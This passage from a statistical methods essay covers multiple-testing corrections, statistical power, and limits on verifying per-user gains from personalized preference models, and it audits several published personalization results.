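| 1 | 14–1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10–0 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 7–0 | 0.0156 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 7–0 | 0.0156 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 9–1 | 0.0215 | 0.025 |
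| 6 | 6–0 | 0.0313 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 5–0 | 0.0625 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 5–1 | 0.2188 | 0.040 |
| 9 (Ruth) | 4–2 | 0.6875 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 3–3 | 1.0000 | 0.050 |

Six users have significant results without a correction. Bonferroni and Holm both keep only the first two. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first five, because the fifth user is the last to meet the cutoff. The third user narrowly misses the cutoff in their own row but still counts as a finding because a later user passes.

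The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Tests for users who judge the same prompts aren't fully independent, so the evaluator should check by simulation whether the dependence matters.

A correction also has to cover every test the evaluator ran, including those that don't appear in the report. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were no longer significant (calc.). An evaluator who tries five personalized models on 1,000 users has to correct for 5,000 tests.

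### What few comparisons do to these corrections

Both Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg were designed for p-values that can take any value between 0 and 1. A user with six discordant comparisons can only have a p-value of 0.031, 0.219, 0.688 or 1, and a user with five can never have a significant result. The standard procedures are far too strict because they don't account for these limits on the possible p-values.

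A user with six wins and no losses has a p-value of 0.031. Among the 1,000 users with 15 comparisons each and *d* = 0.2, we would find that result significant using Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 625 users had p-values that low, because 625 × 0.05/1,000 is 0.031. This can't happen, because a p-value that low requires at least six discordant comparisons, and only about 61 of the users have that many.

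Tarone's correction (1990) removes the tests that can't reach the significance cutoff. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014), which uses the correction to search collections of graphs for patterns, explains that these tests can't produce false positives, so they add nothing to the family-wise error rate.

The evaluator tries the divisors 1, 2, 3 and so on, and counts how many users could reach the resulting cutoff if one model won all their discordant comparisons. The right divisor is the first one that is at least as large as this count:

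| Divisor | Cutoff | Discordant comparisons needed | Users who have that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 4 |

The evaluator can therefore divide by 4 instead of 1,000, so eight unanimous wins are enough instead of 16. This doesn't bias the test because the divisor depends only on how many discordant comparisons each user has, not on which model won them.

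Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, point out that under Tarone's correction, a finding at a strict significance level can disappear at a more lenient one, because the correction then counts more users. Their method avoids this by using all the p-values each user could have, rather than just the smallest. For each candidate cutoff, it adds up each user's probability of reaching it without a true gain, and it chooses the largest cutoff for which the total is at most 5%.

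With a cutoff of 0.0156 in the table of ten users, the user with 15 discordant comparisons would reach the cutoff by chance with probability 0.0074. The probability is 0.0020 for each of the two users with ten discordant comparisons and 0.0156 for each of the two with seven. The other five users can't reach it. These probabilities sum to 0.043, so the cutoff is allowed. The next possible cutoff, 0.0215, would raise the total to 0.082.

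Zhu and Guo also developed a stepwise version, which recalculates the cutoff after each finding, as Holm's procedure does. Here is what each method finds among the ten users:

| Method | Error rate it limits | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | none for the group | 6 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | family-wise | 2 |
| Tarone | family-wise | 2 |
| Zhu and Guo, one step | family-wise | 4 |
| Zhu and Guo, stepwise | family-wise | 5 |
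| Benjamini–Hochberg | false discovery | 5 |

The stepwise version finds as many users as Benjamini–Hochberg and gives the stronger guarantee. Zhu and Guo proved that this guarantee holds however the tests are related. The stepwise version is a better default than Bonferroni for sparse preference data.

Discrete false-discovery methods use the same idea. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg allows for 31 p-values of 0.031 or lower among 1,000 users without a true gain, but the users with short histories would produce only about 1.6. A discrete method uses the lower number. For false findings to make up at most 5% of the list, it then needs 32 findings at this cutoff instead of 625. (The simplest version has no general guarantee, and later ones use somewhat stricter cutoffs to provide one.)

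The evaluator could also use the mid-p-values described earlier, which are less strict than ordinary p-values. The difference can be large when many tests have the same few possible results. In one example from the 2014 paper *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions*, mid-p-values lead to a finding for all 153 genes in a group, while ordinary p-values lead to none. In another example, with 50 tests, Tarone's correction yields four findings with ordinary p-values and six with mid-p-values.

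Randomized p-values go further by adding a random number to break ties. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) notes that randomized p-values are uniformly distributed when there is no effect, as standard corrections assume. But two evaluators with identical data could reach different conclusions about Ruth, which is hard to defend in a report about individual people.

None of these methods makes up for a lack of data. If all 1,000 users gained 20 points, the most that *d* = 0.2 allows, Tarone's correction would detect about four of them. If they all gained 5 points, it would usually detect none.

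### The best-looking of 1,000 users

Reports on personalization often include an example of a user for whom it worked particularly well. If the evaluator chose that user after seeing the results, the example is nearly worthless as evidence. The table shows the largest observed gain to expect among 1,000 users when nobody truly gains and *d* is 0.2:

| Comparisons per user | Typical gain of the best-looking user |
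|---|---|
| 7 | 57 points |
| 15 | 33 or 40 points |
| 50 | about 20 points |
| 200 | about 10 points |
| 1,875 | about 3 points |

The worst-looking user appears to lose just as much, so an example of dramatic harm is no more reliable.

When true gains do differ, the users with the largest observed gains tend to have true gains above the average, but by much less than their observed gains are. In the population used earlier, with a mean gain of 2 points and a τ of 5, the top 20 of 1,000 users have observed gains of about 27 points or more, while their true gains average between 6 and 7 points.

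Selection can also happen before anyone runs a formal test. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, return to the study of attractive parents and their daughters described earlier. Its author used one of three survey waves and compared the most attractive of five groups with the other four combined. Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons that would have been equally natural. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would require a p-value below 0.0025, and the reported one was 0.015.

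The most convincing way to check a selected user's gain is to collect new comparisons from that user. The new data don't include the chance results that made the user look good, so they give an unbiased estimate of the gain. The evaluator should fix the list of users, the model and the test before collecting the new comparisons.

Fresh data also make the correction milder, because it only has to cover the selected users. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 users and *d* = 0.2, detecting a 10-point gain with 80% power takes about 280 new comparisons per user, or roughly 5,700 in total. Testing all 1,000 users this way would take about 460 per user, or 460,000 in total. If the evaluator asks the 20 selected users only about pairs on which the models disagree, about 60 choices per user are enough.

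The follow-up still depends on choosing the right users in the first round, which is hard to do reliably with only 15 comparisons each. The 20 users who look best in that round have true gains of 6 or 7 points on average, so many of them would fail a follow-up designed to detect a 10-point gain.

Using half of the existing data for selection and the other half for confirmation requires no new data, but it leaves very few comparisons per user in each half. The result can also depend on the split, as it did in the depression data described earlier. When Li and Brunskill added a real benefit to data from a job training program, it went undetected in 11 of 100 random splits into two halves.

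### Does a hierarchical model make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for multiple comparisons guard against the wrong error. Hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so they would rather measure errors in an effect's sign and size.

The Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its confidence interval further with every additional test. A hierarchical model instead shrinks the estimates toward each other, so few differences remain significant when the true effects hardly differ.

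The shrinkage weight *w* derived earlier determines the size of this built-in correction. An evaluator can compare two users by dividing the difference between their observed gains by its standard error. A hierarchical model multiplies that ratio by √*w*. With 15 comparisons per user, *d* = 0.2 and τ = 5 points, *w* is 0.158 and √*w* is 0.40, so the observed difference has to be 4.9 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as clear under the model.

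They tested the argument in 1,000 simulations based on the study of coaching in eight schools. Each simulation made all 28 pairwise comparisons between the schools. The standard errors of the schools' estimates ranged from 9 to 18 test points.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Analysis | Significant differences | Of these, correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates, no correction | 7% | 63% |
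| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates, no correction | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller true effects, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The model used a uniform prior, so the improvement didn't come from extra information about the schools.

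A hierarchical model can be less cautious than a false-discovery correction. Gelman and colleagues also compared average math scores across US states, where real differences are large relative to the noise, and the hierarchical model identified more differences than the correction did.

The model can list users who appear to gain from personalization and estimate how many of them don't. In the population with a mean gain of 2 points and a τ of 5, about 115 of 1,000 users with 15 comparisons each would have observed gains of 20 points or more. Each of these users has some probability of not truly gaining, and the average of these probabilities, about 13%, is the expected share of mistakes on the list. If the evaluator wants to be 97.5% sure about each user, fewer than one in 1,000 qualifies.

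The 13% figure depends on true gains following a normal curve. In the earlier population, where 20% of users gain 12 points and the rest lose half a point, the list would be about as long, but roughly 45% of the people on it would not gain. Few datasets have enough users to tell these two populations apart. Gelman and colleagues could reply that mistaking a half-point loss for a gain hardly matters, and for many decisions they would be right. But it does matter if a company tells these users that personalization is helping them.

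The model also treats users as interchangeable unless it includes known differences between them, such as language. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that building such a model can be difficult.

Their argument that effects are never exactly zero is also weaker for preference models than for social programs. With *PEBS*, for example, every user's gain was exactly zero.

The most important limit of a hierarchical model, which the earlier coverage calculations showed, is that it controls errors on average across users but doesn't guarantee any error rate for an individual user such as Ruth. A claim about a named user needs a test of that user's own data, corrected for multiple testing if the evaluator has tested other users too.

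### Can a study show that every user gains?

Showing that every user gains requires no correction for multiple tests, because all the tests have to succeed. If the evaluator requires a significant gain from each user at the 5% level, the probability of wrongly declaring that everybody gains is at most 5%. A correction is needed to show that at least one user gains, because a single success is enough and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive.

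If 1,000 users all truly gain and each user's test has 80% power, the chance that all 1,000 tests succeed is practically zero. For an 80% chance that they all succeed, each test needs 99.98% power. With one-sided tests, *d* = 0.2 and a true gain of 5 points for everyone, reaching that power takes about 2,100 comparisons per user.

Personalization can make predictions worse even for large groups while improving them on average. *When Personalization Harms Performance* shows that when models use personal characteristics such as sex or age, some groups can get worse predictions as a result of sharing them. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from census data. Adding sex, race and immigration status to a model lowered its overall error rate by 0.2 points, but raised it in six of eight groups, by as much as 2.8 points.

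They define the Benefit of Personalization as the smallest gain of any group:

benefit = min over groups (error rate of the generic model − error rate of the personalized model)

The test compares the hypothesis that at least one group is worse off with the personalized model against the hypothesis that every group gains at least ε (epsilon), an amount the evaluator chooses in advance. In the simplest version, the evaluator calculates each group's observed gain and concludes that every group benefits if the smallest gain is above ε.

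That version works badly with many groups. If every group's true gain is exactly ε, each has about a 50% chance of an observed gain below ε, so with 1,000 groups some will almost certainly fall short. A cutoff between zero and ε would be more sensible.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible test. They measure the probability of error as the average of two rates: how often the test declares a benefit for all when a group is worse off, and how often it fails to declare one when everybody gains at least ε. They conclude that even with data on all 8 billion people, no test can reliably verify a 1-point gain for every group if the model uses 19 or more yes-or-no characteristics. With 19 characteristics there are 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each, and the error probability by their formula is 97%.

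That figure can't be right as an average of the two error rates, because a test that never declares a benefit makes the first error 0% of the time and the second 100%, and so already achieves an average of 50%. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that never exceeds 50% and also covers groups of different sizes and outcomes other than right or wrong predictions. With this bound and an error limit of 25%, the maximum for the same 8 billion people is 16 characteristics.

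Their proof compares two situations that are hard to tell apart. In one, personalization makes no difference to any group. In the other, it harms one group by ε, but the evaluator doesn't know which. (They show that this is as hard as the original problem, in which the evaluator has to verify a gain.) The more groups there are, the more likely it is that an unharmed one looks harmed by chance. For *J* groups of *n* observations each and predictions that are right or wrong, the result is

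probability of error ≥ ½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^*n* − 1) / (2√*J*))

Setting the probability of error to 25% and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 + *J*) / ln(1 + ε²)

Both papers study groups defined by characteristics such as age and race. The formula can also be applied to individual users by treating each user as a group and each comparison as an observation, although neither paper does this. With 1,024 users, verifying that every user gains at least 5 points then requires at least about 2,780 comparisons per user. Verifying a gain of 10 points requires about 700.

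These numbers describe the worst case, in which the two models disagree on every comparison. If they disagree on a share *d*, the same proof works with ε²/*d* in place of ε², which lowers the requirement considerably:

| Users | 5-point gain, worst case | 5-point gain, *d* = 0.2 | 10-point gain, worst case | 10-point gain, *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 960 | 190 | 240 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 2,780 | 560 | 700 | 140 |
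| 1 million | 5,530 | 1,110 | 1,390 | 280 |

The bound is also a minimum, not a recommended sample size. No test can keep the error below 25% in every situation the bound covers if it has fewer comparisons, and having more does not guarantee that such a test exists. The 2,100 comparisons calculated above for separate tests at *d* = 0.2 are nearly four times the corresponding minimum of 560, partly because those tests meet stricter error limits.

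Testing can be unreliable even with a few large groups when the required gain is small. Cornelis and colleagues used records of 13,337 hospital patients to predict whether a stay would exceed three days. Adding age and race raised accuracy by 0.3 points overall but appeared to lower it by 2.2 points for the smallest of four groups, nonwhite patients aged 18 to 45. For a required gain of 0.2 points, the lower bound on the probability of error was above 40%, so no test could reliably tell whether all four groups benefited.

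Estimating the smallest gain is no easier than testing it. A second bound by Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that, with 1,024 users and 15 comparisons each, any estimate of it has a typical error of at least 15 points in the worst case.

Users in PRISM and Community Alignment have supplied far too few comparisons for any of these tests. The 40 annotators in Reddit TL;DR have about 1,875 held-out pairs each. If those pairs are independent, *d* is 0.2, and each annotator truly gains at least 5 points, separate one-sided tests would need about 1,400 pairs per person for an 80% chance of showing that all 40 gain.

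## How well powered are published personalization claims?

On chatbot data, most of the gains examined below are too small for their tests to detect reliably. They may be real, but the data can't separate them from chance. Some of the clearest results are losses, in which personalized models predict people's choices worse than a generic model does. Numbers without a named source are again calculations under the stated assumptions.

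### An audit of language processing from 2020

Card and colleagues estimated how common underpowered experiments were in their own field. At the time, researchers often compared models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and claimed progress when a new model beat the best earlier score. Card and colleagues examined 14 papers with 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement. Their power calculations also required knowing how often two models agree, which they estimated from the predictions of ten strong models.

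| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

The average claimed gain was below the minimum on the three smallest tasks and above it on the others. An estimated 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant if tested. Most of the papers reported no significance test.

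Studies with human raters appeared to have less power. Card's team examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69% of them used 100 items or fewer. With three raters per item and typical variation between raters, a study of 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. About a third of the experiments didn't report how many ratings each item received.

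These figures are six years old and describe other kinds of experiments, so they don't show how common the problem is in personalization research. The papers discussed next don't either, because they are a small, non-random selection.

### Claimed gains and detectable gains

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria before it scores two answers. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) retested several published methods alongside generic models.

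The table shows the difference in accuracy between each personalized model and a generic model, calculated from the reported accuracies. Papers often emphasize a different number, because many mainly compare their method with other personalized ones. The last column assumes *d* = 0.2, τ = 5 points and independent comparisons.

| Paper and data | Users | Test comparisons per user | Difference from the generic model | What the reported interval or spread covers | Minimum detectable average gain |
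|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, fine-tuned models, Chatbot Arena | 89 | 3 (calc.) | −2.5 to +1.4 points | Choice of test data, for one model's accuracy | 7.6 points |
| The same, PRISM | 378 | about 8 (calc.) | −1.6 to +0.5 points | The same | 2.4 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 89 | 3 (calc.) | +2.3 and +5.5 points | Five runs | 7.6 points |
| The same, PRISM | 378 | about 8 (calc.) | +2.1 and +2.8 points | Five runs | 2.4 points |
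| *PerSPL*, Chatbot Arena | 38 | 15 | +2.8 points | Five training seeds | 5.7 points |
| The same, Reddit TL;DR | 40 | not reported | +5.8 and +6.6 points | Five training seeds | at least 2.2 points |
| Rezk and colleagues, published methods, PRISM | 139 | fewer than 14.5 | −12.0 to −3.6 points | Probably training seeds | over 3.0 points |
| Ma and colleagues, Bradley–Terry models with and without a user profile | 2,830 | 1 constructed pair | −1.9 and +1.9 points | Choice of questions, for six other models | 2.4 points |

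The minimums are probably too low for pairs of very different models. P-GenRM and a Bradley–Terry model could easily disagree on 40% of comparisons, which would raise the minimum to 3.3 points on PRISM and 10.6 on Chatbot Arena.

No interval in the table both covers the gain itself and accounts for how results would vary with a different sample of users. *PEBS*, discussed earlier, calculated such an interval, but for errors in predicted ratings.

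### SynthesizeMe: four comparisons out of 284

Ryan's team fine-tuned three sizes of Llama model to predict choices, with and without the user descriptions that SynthesizeMe writes. Every accuracy they report for these models on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 284. This makes it possible to recover the counts:

| Model | Generic | With a description of the user | With a description and examples of past choices |
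|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 196 | 196 | 189 |
| Llama 8B | 194 | 191 | 198 |
| Llama 70B | 203 | 205 | 205 |

The largest improvement is a net four comparisons. It cannot be significant on a sign test, because even four wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.125. The largest loss, a net seven comparisons, would be significant only if the two models disagreed on nine or fewer of the 284.

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements lie within the confidence intervals, which are about ±5 points on Chatbot Arena. They recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompting a language model that acts as a judge. They count improvements in three of six settings, but this count uses the better of the two personalized versions in each. Across all twelve results on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, four went up, seven went down and one stayed the same, with an average change of −0.3 points.

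User descriptions may still be useful for fine-tuned models despite this result. Only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples included one, since most users had too little data, so the models had few chances to learn how to use them.

The results for judges are better. SynthesizeMe's headline improvement of 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena is over another personalized method, which keeps a running list of facts about the user. Its best version beat a generic judge by 0.5, 7.9 and 5.3 points with the three Llama models on Chatbot Arena, and by 0.6, 2.4 and 3.4 points on PRISM. Some of these gains reach the minimums in the table, although choosing the best of several versions on the test data exaggerates them.

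Even so, the personalized judges were much less accurate than the generic fine-tuned models. With Llama 70B, the best personalized judge trailed by 9.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.7 on PRISM. A company with enough data to fine-tune a generic model would do better to use the generic model.

### P-GenRM: a real improvement with an uncertain cause

Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark and reported an average improvement of 2.31 points over earlier methods. P-GenRM's gain on PRISM over a generic fine-tuned model was 2.1 points with 8 billion parameters and 2.8 with 70 billion. Both gains are close to the minimum detectable gain.

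When the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 16 scores based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users, its advantage over the generic model rose to 4.8 points on PRISM and 8.7 on Chatbot Arena. The PRISM figure is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from personalization. P-GenRM reasons at length before scoring an answer, and its training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. The Bradley–Terry model had neither benefit. The main comparisons don't include the right control, a generic P-GenRM trained the same way but without any information about the user.

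Another result in the paper partly fills this gap. When P-GenRM used only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM and from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena. This resembles the swap test described earlier but is more demanding, because the other users were chosen for their similarity. The drop on PRISM is far too large to be explained by which users happened to be tested. However, part of it may reflect differences in topic rather than preferences, since a description inferred from someone else's conversations may not fit the current topic.

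The paper describes its uncertainty figures as standard errors over five runs. P-GenRM's is 1.85 points on Chatbot Arena, which implies a standard deviation of 4.1 points between single runs (1.85 × √5). If a model with this accuracy made 284 independent random predictions in each run, the standard deviation would be only 2.6 points. Either retraining added a lot of variation or the figures are mislabeled.

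### PerSPL: seed variation on 571 comparisons

*PerSPL* learns each user's preferences from a few comparisons, uses the result to label a large pool of answers the user never rated, and trains on those labels too. On Chatbot Arena it beat LoRe, the best of the other methods, by 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 3.20.

The interval comes from five training seeds. Each seed divided the same 38 people at random into 19 whose data helped train the shared part of the model and 19 newcomers. The evaluators calculated the difference between PerSPL and LoRe for each seed, then resampled those five differences 20,000 times. The people and their 571 test comparisons never changed. (One method, VPL, couldn't process the longest examples and used only 555.)

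Like the intervals from reruns discussed earlier, this interval doesn't account for variation from the choice of users. The evaluators also tested Skywork-Reward V2, a generic model, without further training. Its overall accuracy was 78.61%, with a standard deviation of zero.

With *d* = 0.2 and τ = 5 points, the interval for PerSPL's advantage over LoRe would be roughly −1.8 to +6.2 points. Two similar personalized models may disagree on fewer than 20% of comparisons. But even if the advantage were the same for every user, the interval would exclude zero only if the models disagreed on about 7% of comparisons or fewer.

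Five values are also too few for an ordinary bootstrap, which produces an interval only about 63% as wide as the standard *t* interval. The *t* interval here would run from about 0.3 to 4.1 points. An appendix to the paper calls its intervals a descriptive summary of variation over the five seeds, but the conclusion says they support the gain on Chatbot Arena.

*PerSPL*'s result on Reddit TL;DR is stronger. Its advantage of about 6 points over the generic Bradley–Terry model is well above the minimum detectable gain for 40 annotators, which would be 2.2 points with unlimited test comparisons and 3.0 points with only 100 from each. However, the generic model was unstable. With 100 training examples per annotator, its accuracy varied between seeds by more than 4 points and averaged slightly less than that of the untrained Skywork model. PerSPL was also trained on nearly 150,000 unlabeled answers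 that the generic model was not trained on. The evaluation left out methods that train one generic model on such data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra answers.

### Personalized RewardBench: narrow intervals around the wrong quantity

Ma and colleagues used between 767 and 1,074 questions in each of three subject areas, enough to measure each model's accuracy to within about 3 points. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't measure effects on individual users, and no user chose between the answers. It can still show whether user profiles improve average agreement with the written criteria.

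Ma's team fine-tuned five kinds of model on Chatbot Arena data, each with and without a user profile. The table gives the change in accuracy when they added the profile, averaged over all 2,830 questions:

| Method | Llama 3B (calc.) | Llama 8B (calc.) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −1.9 points | +1.9 points |
| GPO | +2.4 points | +0.9 points |
| VPL | +1.3 points | +2.2 points |
| PAL | −5.8 points | +5.7 points |
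| SynthesizeMe | −2.2 points | −0.4 points |

At *d* = 0.2, a change of more than about 1.6 points in either direction would be significant. A researcher could therefore report that profiles significantly help Bradley–Terry models and PAL after testing only the larger Llama model, or report significant harm from the same profiles after testing only the smaller one. More questions would make both results more certain but wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because it comes from differences in the underlying model and its training.

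The comparison also isn't entirely clean. According to the implementation notes, the Bradley–Terry model "without" a profile still received some information about the user.

The paired answers also differ in helpfulness, not only in how well they fit personal taste. Human raters gave the preferred answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. This may be one reason the best generic model picked the preferred answer up to 76% of the time without any information about the user. Ma's team attributes such results to an overlap between personal criteria and general good sense.

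The paper uses 2,830 questions, but its claim about practical usefulness rests on a sample of only six models. The claim is that models which do well on the benchmark also produce better personalized answers when developers use them to steer a chatbot. The rank correlation across the six models was 0.26 for one way of steering and 0.37 for the other. With a sample this small, it has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

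Rezk and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that accuracy hardly predicts how well a model steers a chatbot. In their test on Reddit summaries with their smallest chatbot, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how well the steered chatbot ranked answers was 0.41. That figure comes from only eight methods, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.9. Neither paper tested enough models to establish whether accuracy predicts steering.

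### Published methods in other teams' hands

Retests by other teams are useful because those teams have less reason to tune a method until it outperforms the alternatives. The table shows how four published methods compared with a generic model on PRISM. GPO trains a small network to predict choices from earlier ones, VPL compresses a user's choices into a learned code, and PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preference profiles. PReF is the reward-factorization method mentioned earlier.

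| Method | Ryan and colleagues, Llama 8B (calc.) | Zhang and colleagues, Llama 8B (calc.) | Rezk and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B (calc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | −7.8 points | −6.0 points | not tested |
| VPL | −6.1 points | −5.0 points | −9.6 points |
| PAL | −10.1 points | −6.5 points | −7.2 points |
| PReF | not tested | not tested | −3.6 points |

Nearly all of these losses are larger than the studies' minimum detectable gains, and all are in the same direction. The first two columns use the same test users, so they aren't independent evidence. The generic models in those columns also had an advantage because they could train on all the available data, while the personalized methods needed users with enough earlier choices. On Chatbot Arena, the generic model had 23,025 training examples, while the whole filtered benchmark had 1,338 pairs.

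The choice of generic model can even reverse the result. Rezk's team trained two generic models on PRISM. The one that scored an answer from the model's internal state at the last word reached 77.9% accuracy, while the one that averaged a score over all the words reached 62.1%. All the published methods they tested on PRISM, including LoRe, scored below the stronger generic model but would have appeared to gain between 4 and 12 points over the weaker one.

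The paper gives PAL's accuracy on PRISM a ± of only 0.42 points, but with roughly 2,000 comparisons available, sampling error alone would be at least 1 point. The ± therefore probably reflects variation across training seeds rather than sampling error.

Personalization did clearly better on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which users had one of two simple style preferences. PAL beat the generic model there by 13 points, and LoRe beat it by 9. With 31 test users and at most 100 comparisons each, the minimum detectable gain is about 3.4 points or somewhat more, so these gains are unlikely to be chance. Methods that work when tastes fall into two groups may still fail when people differ in many small ways, as they probably do in PRISM.

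### An error that no significance test would catch

Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce the accuracies published for LoRe. According to their paper, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that an error in the released data-preparation code had affected the published numbers. On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on, but only about 61% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the generic reward model it started from.

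Significance tests and confidence intervals measure how much a result could change by chance if somebody repeated the same procedure on other data, so they don't detect errors in the procedure itself. Suppose a formatting error raises a method's measured accuracy from 60% to 75%. With 500 test comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 79%. With 50,000, it runs from 74.6% to 75.4%, which is narrower but still centered on the wrong value. Resampling whole users or retraining with new seeds wouldn't reveal the error either.

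An evaluator can also check for such errors by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the raw data, before any formatting, and rerunning the entire procedure. Accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, something in the data preparation reveals which answer is labeled "preferred". This check catches only one kind of error, and a fresh implementation by another team can catch more. Eldagla's team describes its result as the closest replication it could obtain, so the exact size of the correction to LoRe remains uncertain.

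The error may have spread to papers that compare their methods with LoRe, since inflated results for LoRe can make a good method look bad. *PerSPL* ran LoRe's released code but prepared its own data, so it may have avoided the problem.

### Is it fair to ask for more power?

Even when studies are small, gains that recur across independent datasets can together provide stronger evidence than any one study. If the true gain in each study equals one standard error, a single study has only 17% power, but pooling eight such studies gives 80%.

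The repeated gains in these papers mostly come from the same people. Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe with seven further judge models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. All seven improved on PRISM, by 1.3 points on average. If the results were independent, seven improvements out of seven would have a p-value of 0.016. But all seven models judged the same 378 users' choices, so a description that happened to suit those choices could help every model. If each gain has a standard error of 0.85 points, the average is clearly significant when the gains have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, but not when the correlation is 0.6. Ryan's team could calculate this correlation from the individual predictions. I still consider these results fair evidence of a small average gain for judges, and better evidence than any single model provides.

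*PerSPL* has the highest average accuracy in all its main comparisons, which cover four datasets. Two of the datasets use simulated users, and the two Reddit TL;DR settings share the same 40 annotators. That leaves two independent samples of real people, 78 in total.

Simulated users avoid the shortage of data. In one of *PerSPL*'s tests, 200 simulated users supplied 1,000 test comparisons each, enough to detect a 4-point gain for a single user at *d* = 0.2. But their preferences are limited to the kind built into the simulation. Like the simulated users described earlier, these were mixtures of ten reward models, which suits methods that also describe a person as a mixture.

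The ranking of two competing methods also reversed when real people replaced these simulated users. LoRe beat MRM, the method of Cai and colleagues, by 2.5 to 5.9 points in the simulation, but MRM beat LoRe by about 3 points with the real annotators of Reddit TL;DR. Simulated users are better suited to checking whether a method can learn a known preference from 15 comparisons than to estimating how much real people would gain.

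A third defense is that an early paper only has to show that an idea can work, and later studies can measure how well. This is reasonable for a paper that introduces a new method and makes no claim about its rank. But most of these papers present a table of competing methods and emphasize the highest number. If seven equally good methods were tested on the 284 Chatbot Arena comparisons and disagreed with each other on 20% of them, the top score would typically be about 2.5 points above their average. That is as large as several of the gains in the table of published claims.

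Later studies can build on earlier ones only if their results can be combined, so Card and colleagues recommend releasing trained models and anonymized raw data. For a per-user gain, publishing each anonymous user's number of test comparisons, wins and losses would be enough. Even a study of 38 people would then be useful, because others could add its users to their own.
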